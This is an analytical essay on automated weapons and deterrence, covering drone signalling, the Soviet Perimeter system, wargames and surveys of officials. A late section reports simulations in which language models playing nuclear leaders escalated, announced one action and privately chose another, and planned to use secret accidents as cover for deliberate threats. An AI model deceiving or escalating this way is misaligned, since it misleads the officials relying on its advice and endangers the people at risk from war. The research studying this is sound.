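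Suppose the defender sends drones instead. Resolved defenders are as likely to send drones as ships, but 80 per cent of bluffers would also send drones. The group that sends drones contains 135 resolved defenders and 680 bluffers, so the adversary's belief that the defender is resolved rises only to 17 per cent, and it attacks.

The defender can tie its hands by programming the drones to fire on an invading force without waiting for an order. Suppose the adversary thinks there is a 17 per cent chance that the defender's leaders would choose to respond, and a 10 per cent chance that the drones would fire even if the leaders wanted to give in. The total chance of a response is then 17 per cent plus a tenth of the remaining 83, or about 25 per cent, which is enough to deter an attack.

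But drones that can fire without an order may also fire without provocation. If the chance of this is 0.5 per cent each day, the chance that it happens at least once in a 30-day standoff is 14 per cent. Suppose the adversary would then lose 40, as it would from a full response. Holding back now means an average loss of 5.6, so the adversary prefers to attack unless the chance of a response is above 31 per cent. Deterrence fails again because, although the adversary takes the threat as seriously as before, it would lose only about 2.5 on average by attacking, less than by waiting.

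| What the defender sends | Chance of a response | Chance needed to deter | Adversary's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed ships | 35% | 20% | Holds back |
| Drones that wait for orders | 17% | 20% | Attacks |
| Drones that may respond automatically | 25% | 20% | Holds back |
| The same drones, which may also fire unprovoked | 25% | 31% | Attacks |

Schelling considers a similar danger, a watchdog that sometimes bites people who are not trespassing, and treats those bites as a drawback for the owner. They can also weaken deterrence, because a passer-by who might get bitten anyway has less reason to stay off the lawn. Making the dog less likely to bite may not help. If the defender halves both the chance of an automatic response and the daily chance of unprovoked fire, the total chance of a response falls to 21 per cent, but deterrence still requires 26 per cent.

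### Which assumptions matter most

The most doubtful assumption is probably the size of the adversary's loss from unprovoked fire. A stray missile that kills a few sailors would normally be a much smaller loss than a failed invasion, unless it started a war. If the loss were 10 instead of 40, the chance needed to deter would be only 23 per cent, and the automatic drones would still work. They stop deterring if the loss is above about 17.

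At 0.5 per cent a day, the drones still deter an adversary that expects the standoff to last 12 days or less. They could therefore help during a short crisis but make a long one more dangerous.

The calculation also assumes that by attacking, the adversary escapes the risk of unprovoked fire, perhaps because it destroys the drones first. If the drones survived an unopposed attack and were just as likely to fire unprovoked over the next month, the adversary would lose about 6.6 on average by attacking and 5.6 by waiting, so it would wait.

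The comparison between ships and drones depends on the share of bluffers who would send each. In this example, any force deters if 90 per cent of resolved defenders and fewer than about 64 per cent of bluffers would send it. A very expensive fleet of drones might meet that condition, while crewed ships already in the area might not.

The assumption that bluffers never respond is especially hard to defend for drones, because a leader who would not risk sailors for the island might risk machines. If one bluffer in ten would fight with drones, the chance of a response would again be 25 per cent, without any automatic setting or risk of unprovoked fire. Drones may therefore be weak evidence that a leader cares about the island and still make her more likely to fight for it. Surveys and wargames could test how officials weigh these two effects.

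The example also fixes how often bluffers send each force, whereas in Fearon's models leaders choose their signals strategically. It assumes that the adversary knows every figure and cares only about averages, but no government can look up the daily chance that its own drones will fire unprovoked, let alone its adversary's estimate of that chance. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5* points out that Schelling's kind of brinkmanship assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war, and recalls the historian Marc Trachtenberg's warning about dealing in abstractions.

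### When nobody meant the message

If one of the drones fires across the bow of an adversary's patrol boat, the adversary may take the shot as a warning from a leader who is prepared to go further. If a software fault caused the shot, it is evidence of how the software behaves, but the adversary may respond as though a leader had threatened it.

The adversary may also make the opposite mistake and, if the drones have misfired before, dismiss a real warning shot as another fault. Suppose that over a month there is a 14 per cent chance of an accidental shot and the same chance that the leader orders a warning shot. An adversary that sees one shot can only guess whether it was intended. The leader can call to say it was an accident, but she might say the same if she had ordered the shot and regretted it.

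Restraint also becomes harder to interpret. A captain who holds fire while a patrol boat harasses her ship shows that she does not want a fight, at least for now. A drone may hold fire only because the boat did not match its target profile.

Machines can also fail to interpret signals from people. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, describe law scholar Ashley Deeks's scenario, in which encounters between autonomous underwater vehicles escalate into war, partly because one of the systems cannot interpret a warning shot. Erskine and Miller argue that states judge how likely an adversary is to fight by assuming that human deliberation, fear and forbearance guide the adversary's choices. That assumption may be wrong when a machine responds by itself or when leaders accept a machine's recommendation without question.

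A warning shot works because the person it is aimed at can infer why somebody would miss on purpose. That inference is difficult to put into a target profile, although a designer could teach a drone to recognise some standard warnings. Deeks's case is hypothetical, and people also misread each other's warnings.

### Perimeter and the "Dead Hand"

The most famous example of tying hands by machine is Perimeter, a Soviet nuclear command system. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes it as a communication system built to work after an attack on the country's leadership. It used special rockets to transmit launch orders to individual missile silos, bypassing the levels of command in between.

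In a crisis, the leadership would first issue a preliminary command, which allowed a launch order to travel through the system but did not order a launch. The command also authorised at least one reserve command post to give the launch order itself if it confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the country's leaders and the General Staff's central command post were gone.

Accounts differ on whether a person at the reserve post would then have made a choice. In the arrangement often called the Dead Hand, the order would have followed automatically. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer, claimed that such a system could set off a nuclear strike after Russia's leaders were dead. Other specialists considered his theory unlikely but possible, according to The Independent. *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009), from the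 Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarises a later account by the journalist Nicholas Thompson, in which the authority to launch would pass to a person in a bunker. RAND calls Dead Hand an automated system and lists a false indication of attack from it as one of three paths to an inadvertent nuclear conflict.

Podvig concludes from Soviet documents that officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s but that the system never operated in it. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes one of these documents, from 1985, in which the Communist Party official Oleg Belyakov complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory strike system. Under the proposal, the leadership would activate the system in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". The documents are better evidence than the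 more dramatic accounts, but the surviving record is incomplete, and Podvig says it is unknown how much autonomy the reserve post's operators had.

The signal depends on Belyakov's notification, because Perimeter could give an attacker less reason to kill the Soviet leaders only if the attacker knew that their deaths would not prevent retaliation. Perimeter began operating in 1985 and became an open secret only in 1993, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, so it can have done little to deter the United States during the Cold War. When Thompson told James Woolsey, a former CIA director, about the system, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that" (ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*). This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the message had not got through.

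The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes Thompson as saying that the Soviets kept Perimeter secret because they were secretive in general and feared that the Americans would find a way to disable it. He also argues that they built it partly to deter themselves. A leader who received an unclear warning of incoming missiles could risk waiting if he knew that others could retaliate after his death. If so, Perimeter may have been more useful for preventing a hasty Soviet launch than for frightening Washington, and it could prevent one even if kept secret.

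The fear that the Americans would disable the system illustrates Schelling's dilemma that the evidence proving a threat is real may also help the enemy defeat it. The island's defender would face the same dilemma, because to prove that its drones would respond automatically, it might have to reveal how they recognise an invasion, which could help the adversary deceive them. Software is also a poor way to commit oneself because the owner can quietly change it, so an inspector who saw the automatic setting switched on last week would not know whether it was still on.

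An uncertain reputation can still be useful for making threats. In the summer of 2025, former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to Dead Hand in a quarrel with Donald Trump, who said he had ordered two nuclear submarines closer to Russia (Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025)).

### Promises about nuclear weapons

Erskine and Miller acknowledge that automating nuclear retaliation could in principle strengthen deterrence by making retaliation more certain, but they find almost no government interest in automating it. France, Britain and the United States pledged in 2022 to maintain human control of nuclear decisions. In September 2024, 61 states supported a statement on military AI that called human control and involvement crucial in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two months later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that such decisions should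 remain under human control.

The pledges give up some ability to tie hands in return for stronger assurance. This trade is much better for nuclear weapons than for drones around an island. If a state could gain 10 by attacking and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear reply, a chance of retaliation just over 1 per cent would deter it. It may well think that human leaders are at least that likely to retaliate. But a 1 per cent chance of an accidental launch would mean an average loss of 10 even if it held back, as much as it could gain by attacking.

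But the pledges are hard to verify, and they still let AI play a large part in the decision. A US president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons but depends on others for information. The US intelligence community has 18 organisations, and Erskine and Miller expect several to use their own AI systems, so a president might receive conflicting AI assessments during a crisis. They also warn that a leader's role could shrink to endorsing results that nobody in the room can check.

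AI could also affect nuclear decisions by changing what each side thinks it can destroy. Better surveillance might reveal mobile missiles, and better sensors might find submarines. Erskine and Miller do not expect AI to make whole arsenals vulnerable soon. But a government that merely suspects its missiles are exposed has reason to fire them early, and a promise that a person will give the order does not remove it.

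### From a drone's shot to a state's war

A drone can sink a patrol boat without the government operating it having decided to go to war. Selecting and attacking a target is a tactical action, and humanitarian law governs how it is done. Going to war is a separate decision, which the UN Charter restricts. Erskine and Miller argue that debate about military AI has concentrated on tactical actions and neglected the decision to go to war. The UN talks on autonomous weapons, for instance, do not cover software that advises a cabinet on whether to go to war.

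Erskine and Miller describe two ways AI could enter the decision to go to war. One is automated self-defence, where a machine's response to a cyberattack or an approaching vessel amounts to starting a war. The other is decision support, such as software that estimates what an adversary will do.

Automated self-defence makes it harder to keep a tactical incident separate from a state's choice. Suppose the island's drones fire on a patrol boat by mistake, the adversary's automated defences fire back, and both sides lose ships before either leader hears about the first shot. Neither leader has chosen war, and both can still order their forces to stop, but they must now decide with sailors dead and voters demanding revenge. Voters may punish a leader for backing down even though she never made a threat, so the automated exchange has limited her options without her consent.

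Decision-support software leaves the choice with people but may change which signals reach them. Suppose the adversary pulls its ships back from the island to show that it wants to reduce tensions. A diplomat who knows its admirals might recognise the gesture. Software trained on earlier crises might classify the same movement as regrouping and raise its estimate of the chance of an attack from 30 to 60 per cent. If the leader sees only the new estimate, she may prepare for war without knowing that the adversary was trying to avoid it.

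Erskine and Miller call the more direct use of AI in such decisions "imminent and inevitable", though they accept that their proposal is speculative. They point to reported tests of software that predicts adversaries' attacks, and to companies that now offer language models to defence agencies. This makes it plausible that leaders will consult such predictions, but "inevitable" is too strong, because a cabinet can still ask for the raw reports and for the opinion of someone who has met the other side.

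## What experiments and crises show about automation and deterrence

The island example used invented figures for how an adversary interprets a drone and how a leader reacts to losing one. Researchers have tested some of these reactions in surveys and wargames, and there are a few real cases in which states brought down each other's drones. Most of this evidence concerns aircraft that a pilot flies from the ground, so it may not apply to machines that fire without a human decision.

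### Whether uncrewed forces signal less resolve

An adversary should learn very little from seeing a leader send a drone if a bluffing leader would readily send one too. Zegart (2014), a political scientist at Stanford, suggested that low-cost signals sent with drones might come to work better than sending troops. Her later article, *Cheap fights, credible threats*, gives three reasons: a state can sustain a long drone campaign, it can make precise punishment nearly certain, and drones change how much a war costs each side.

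Suppose a government threatens to bomb a militia's camps until the militia leaves a border town. If the government had to send soldiers, the militia might expect voters to turn against the campaign within a year because soldiers were dying. With drones, no soldiers would die, so the militia may believe the threat even if it thinks the government cares little about the town.

A small threat is easier to believe when the government would lose little by carrying it out, but the harm threatened is no greater. Suppose the drone campaign would do the militia 5 units of harm and the militia thinks it 90 per cent likely, while a ground invasion would do 40 units but seems only 10 per cent likely. The expected harm is 4.5 units from the drones and 4 from the invasion, so the drones are the slightly better deterrent. But a militia that values the town at 6 units would stay even if it were certain the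 drones would come. The government could still make it leave by raising the perceived chance of an invasion above 15 per cent.

The article draws partly on a survey of 259 foreign military officers and concludes that costly signals are less credible than theorists assume and that drones can show resolve in new ways. The officers' opinions matter because officers advise governments, but the survey doesn't show whether governments back down when threatened. Stanford's summary limits the argument to states with armed drones that confront states or groups without them, which excludes the war between Russia and Ukraine.

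According to the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), Grieco and Hutto, two critics who studied drones in counterterrorism, accept that drones can change what terrorists stand to gain or lose, but consider them poor at conveying clear threats and assurances of restraint. A militant who has had drones overhead for a year may conclude that the drones will kill him even if he stops fighting. Governments may find it easier to reassure another state because they can talk to it through diplomats.

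*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an exploratory RAND report, drew two seemingly conflicting lessons from a wargame. Crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. Both could be true if observers consider why the replacement happened. An adversary has more reason to doubt a navy's commitment to an island if the navy withdraws sailors only from there than if it is replacing crewed ships everywhere.

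### Whether losing a drone escalates a crisis less

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, each acting as a US planning cell. Every team read that a hostile country had shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft in an ally's airspace. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four teams and a crewed plane for the other three, who read that all four people on board had died. The teams had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

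All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes. None of the four teams that lost a drone did, and they instead proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions and fighter escorts for later flights. If the type of aircraft made no difference, the chance that the three teams recommending strikes would be exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, though seven teams are too few to measure the size of the effect.

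The players' discussions suggest why the responses differed. Some who had lost a drone joked about sending the other country a bill, while an army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." But both groups mostly discussed how to prevent further attacks, and the teams that had lost a drone worried more than Lin-Greenberg had expected about looking weak if they did nothing.

Either the deaths or the mere presence of a crew could explain the difference. A follow-up survey of 158 US officers separated the two by varying whether the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. On average, officers chose a milder response to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived, so the deaths do not fully explain the difference.

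The players were US military personnel responding to a single incident, and elected leaders may care more about public anger. One player called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset", a description that would not fit a rare and secret aircraft. Lin-Greenberg also accepts that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, especially from a state with few drones.

Real incidents broadly fit the result, but they are hard to interpret because they also differ in other ways. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The jet was also the second aircraft Russia had lost to Turkey in two months, which may have made its response harsher.

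In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million. President Trump said that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference", and the United States responded with a cyberattack. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the absence of a crew with preventing a broader war. That is probably too strong. The absence of a crew helped, but the United States still came close to bombing Iran. Trump said that he had stopped airstrikes ten minutes before they were due, after a general told him that about 150 people would die, a toll he called disproportionate to the loss of a drone.

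In March 2023 two Russian fighters harassed a US MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea and dumped fuel on it. The US military said one fighter hit the drone's propeller, forcing its operators to bring it down in the water. Russia denied any contact. The United States protested, published video and resumed its flights, but did not retaliate with force. It would have had a strong reason to avoid fighting a nuclear power even if the aircraft had carried a crew.

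The loss of a crew does not always lead to strikes either. North Korea killed 31 Americans when it shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969. The United States sent a large naval force to the area, but President Nixon decided against bombing.

A milder response to each loss does not necessarily mean fewer crises. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders might be more willing to shoot down a drone if they expected little retaliation. Suppose an adversary shoots down two of every 100 crewed flights, and one of these losses leads to a strike. It shoots down ten of every 100 drone flights, but only one loss in twenty leads to a strike, for an average of half a strike. Drones then lead to half as many strikes per flight, but if they are cheap enough for the state to make 400 flights, the average rises to two strikes.

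In a later book, Lin-Greenberg argues that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. A government can shoot down a drone without killing anyone, which gives it an option between protesting and killing a pilot. It may use that option instead of a more violent response, or in a dispute where it would otherwise only have protested.

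### Whether automation makes a threat more believable

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether people find a nuclear threat more credible when a computer would carry it out. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against the invaders. British respondents read a vague warning, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning. In one version of the threat, people kept control of the launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically once Russian sensors detected an attack.

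The first survey, in September 2023, covered 800 members of the public. Their average estimate of the chance that Russia would carry out its threat was 12.3 percentage points higher for the automated version. Twenty per cent strongly opposed crossing Russia's line in the automated version, compared with 10.9 per cent in the version under human control. A second survey of about 1,060 people dropped the statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

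In October 2024 the researchers presented the second survey's scenario to 117 members of the British parliament, who read both versions of the explicit threat in random order.

| MPs' average answer | Vague warning | Explicit threat under human control | Explicit automated threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
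| Chance of accidental nuclear use if NATO holds back | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs thought Russia was hardly more likely to carry out the automated threat, but their support for defying it was about 9 percentage points lower, or roughly ten people in a group this size. The statistical tests counted only differences in the predicted direction. On the 7-point scale, a difference as large as the one between the two explicit threats would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time on that test, but about 8 per cent if differences in either direction counted.

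A threat deters by making defiance more dangerous than compliance, so the risk of an accident despite compliance weakens it. By the MPs' average estimates, crossing the line added 12.2 points to the chance of nuclear use when people controlled the launch and 10.9 points when a computer did. Similarly, in the first public survey, automation raised the estimated chance of nuclear use after defiance by 12.3 points and that of an accident despite compliance by more than 13. On these figures, automation weakened the assurance that compliance was safe about as much as it strengthened the threat.

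People still became less willing to defy Russia, so they may not have compared the two risks this way. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought voters would forgive them more easily for backing down from a machine.

The scenario leaves out the hardest part of making an automated threat, which is proving that the system is switched on. Respondents read that British and US intelligence had confirmed this. A real government would have to prove it without helping its adversary disable the system, the dilemma that Perimeter's designers faced. Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames in which military officers, officials and academics could hack an opponent's nuclear command system, and many did. An adversary frightened of an automated system may attack it before considering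 giving in.

### Whether machine speed causes unintended escalation

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a fear of "flash wars", in which fast automated systems escalate a conflict unintentionally. There is a precedent in the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped wipe about a trillion dollars off US share prices within minutes. The market recovered, but military losses such as a sunk ship cannot be reversed.

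Suppose two sides' drones trade shots every ten seconds in a clash like the one around the island. Each exchange has a 2 per cent chance of sinking a crewed ship, and the leaders need half an hour to find out and intervene. That allows 180 exchanges, with a 97 per cent chance of at least one sinking. If each drone had to wait for a person after its first shot, the chance would fall to 2 per cent, though that rule would not suit a ship's missile defences.

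The main experimental evidence is a wargame in which, RAND reported in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had. The wargame shows how players can escalate unintentionally, but it cannot show that speed was the cause or how often this would happen, because they did not also play the same crisis at human speed. Researchers could use Lin-Greenberg's method to help test this, giving several teams the same crisis and randomly assigning some of them systems that return fire automatically.

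The best-known example used to argue for a pause is the false alarm of 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming US missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning on as a real attack. If he had, his superiors might have doubted it too. The case still shows that a delay can help catch a false alarm if the person uses it to question the machine.

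### Language models as crisis leaders

Leaders may also ask language models for advice in a crisis. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes early work from 2024 in which Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflict games. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, in which an AI-enabled weapon on an automatic setting misfires and causes Chinese casualties. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and details of the scenario strongly affected their choices.

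Payne then had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns overall. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. Claude reached the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 86 per cent of its appearances, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Each model appeared only 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. The percentages may also overstate actual use, since they appear to include every action above that threshold, and some of those were threats of larger strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent.

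Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. It is hard to say what the nuclear threats achieved without knowing how often players de-escalated after a conventional attack. A threat that stopped an opponent from escalating further but did not make it retreat would also count as a failure by this measure.

The same model could behave very differently under a deadline. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in its four open-ended games against the other models, and lost them all. In games with a deadline, it escalated far more readily and won six of eight. Those games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause. But a defence ministry that tested such a model only in open-ended crises could badly misjudge the advice it would give under a deadline.

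How a model behaves as a simulated leader is weak evidence of how a real leader would behave. The models had no families at risk in the cities they threatened, and the games presented the crisis as something to win. Payne's instructions also described one of the leaders as unpredictable, so a model that used unpredictability as a strategy was partly following its instructions. Payne treats some of the models' reasoning as support for Schelling's ideas about commitment, but the models had very likely been trained on texts that discuss Schelling, so their agreement with him is not independent confirmation.

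The games are better evidence about the models as advisers. If officials gave one of them a similar role in a similar crisis, it might well recommend threats and neglect concessions. Erskine and Miller warn that because these models imitate deliberation so well, leaders may mistake their output for reasoned or even ethical judgement. Payne's models chose the actions themselves, however, while a cabinet could reject a model's advice or ask it for peaceful options. Finding out how often officials would do so would take an experiment with them. Companies have since released newer models, which would need their own tests.

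### Whether an adversary can recognise an accident

Payne's simulation sometimes replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act. Only the affected player knew it was an accident. These accidents happened in 86 per cent of games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. In two of these cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen an extreme but lesser action, which an accident then escalated.

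The affected player also had a reason to keep the accident secret. In one game, Claude reasoned that an accident its opponent did not know about could provide cover for deliberate nuclear threats. Gemini planned to exploit the reputation for recklessness that an accident had given it. If players can benefit from their own accidents, their opponents have good reason to doubt any later explanation.

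Models also made the opposite mistake of taking deliberate actions for errors. Claude often did more than it had announced, and its private reasoning shows that at least some of this was deliberate, but GPT-5.2 attributed the pattern to poor judgement or a lack of control. A government that had heard a great deal about unreliable software might likewise dismiss an intended warning as a malfunction.

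Governments have long risked misreading each other's intentions, even without autonomous weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Soviet officers shot down a US spy plane without Moscow's permission, and President Kennedy considered attacking the missile sites if the Soviets fired on more planes. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of a US nuclear attack. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, officials fed it mainly data that supported their suspicions, and its results contributed to Soviet alarm over a NATO exercise in 1983.

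In the Black Sea incident, pilots were flying the Russian jets, but US officials still could not say immediately whether the collision was intentional, though they were sure the harassment was. Having a pilot on board therefore does not always make an action easy to interpret. But a commander can question a pilot afterwards, while a machine's owner has to rely on its records.

### Rules, hotlines and markings

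The United States and the Soviet Union reduced a similar danger with the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which required ships to keep clear of each other, banned simulated attacks and set out signals for announcing manoeuvres. In 2021 Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a comparable agreement for autonomous systems. States could declare, for example, that their drones will keep a certain distance from crewed ships and never fire first. If a drone then fired on a patrol boat, the adversary would know that the shot was not routine, because it broke the drone's own state's rules, but would still not know whether a fault or an order was to blame.

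A hotline would let the drone's owner explain within minutes. After the Black Sea incident, the US and Russian defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day. But a hotline works only if the other side is willing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that China said had blown off course, China's defence ministry declined a call from its US counterpart.

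An explanation is more convincing if the caller does something that a liar would avoid. Suppose an adversary thinks a drone's shot was equally likely to be an accident or an order. The drone's owner calls to apologise and grounds its whole fleet for two days. If 90 per cent of leaders who had suffered an accident would do this, but only 20 per cent of those who had ordered the shot, the adversary should raise its estimate of the chance of an accident from 50 to 82 per cent. Grounding the fleet is convincing because it leaves the island less protected, but a leader might refuse to do it for the same reason if an invasion seemed close.

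Marking which vehicles have crews would help an adversary avoid killing people by mistake. But Lin-Greenberg's findings suggest that the markings could also show the adversary which vehicles it can destroy at little risk. States would be tempted to mark their drones as crewed, and the markings would lose their value unless inspectors could check them. A marking that showed whether a vehicle could fire on its own would be even harder to check, because that depends on software.

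For nuclear weapons, Schwartz and Horowitz recommend agreements to limit automation, though their results show why a government might want to cheat. They also suggest a threatened state could declare in advance that it will not give in. That may help against a leader who can change his mind, but it would be dangerous against a system that launches automatically, because both sides would then have made it harder for themselves to stop.

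### Where the results agree and conflict

The wargames and the surveys are easier to reconcile if deterrence by drones depends on both a government's willingness to attack with them and its response to losing one. Because no pilot is at risk, a government may find it easy to attack with drones but may also do little when an adversary shoots one down. Zegart's argument concerns the attack, and Lin-Greenberg's concerns the response to a loss. Together they suggest that drones could be a credible means of punishment but a poor tripwire (a force whose destruction is supposed to bring its country into a war). This fits RAND's finding that crewed systems may deter better.

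The evidence on nuclear threats conflicts more sharply. British respondents became less willing to defy Russia after an explicit threat, while most of the language models did not retreat. The respondents made one hypothetical choice, whereas the models played repeated games in which retreating could mean defeat. The surveys are better evidence of how people would respond, although people may act differently in a real nuclear crisis, which is much harder to face than a survey question.

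The milder reaction to losing a drone is the best supported of these results, because it appeared in an experiment with teams, a separate survey and several real incidents. The evidence that automation makes threats more credible is weaker, since the MPs, who are closest to the decision, saw almost no difference. The claim about speed relies mainly on one wargame and on reasoning about how fast machines act. It is also the hardest to test safely, because a realistic trial would need two rival states to let their weapons respond to each other.
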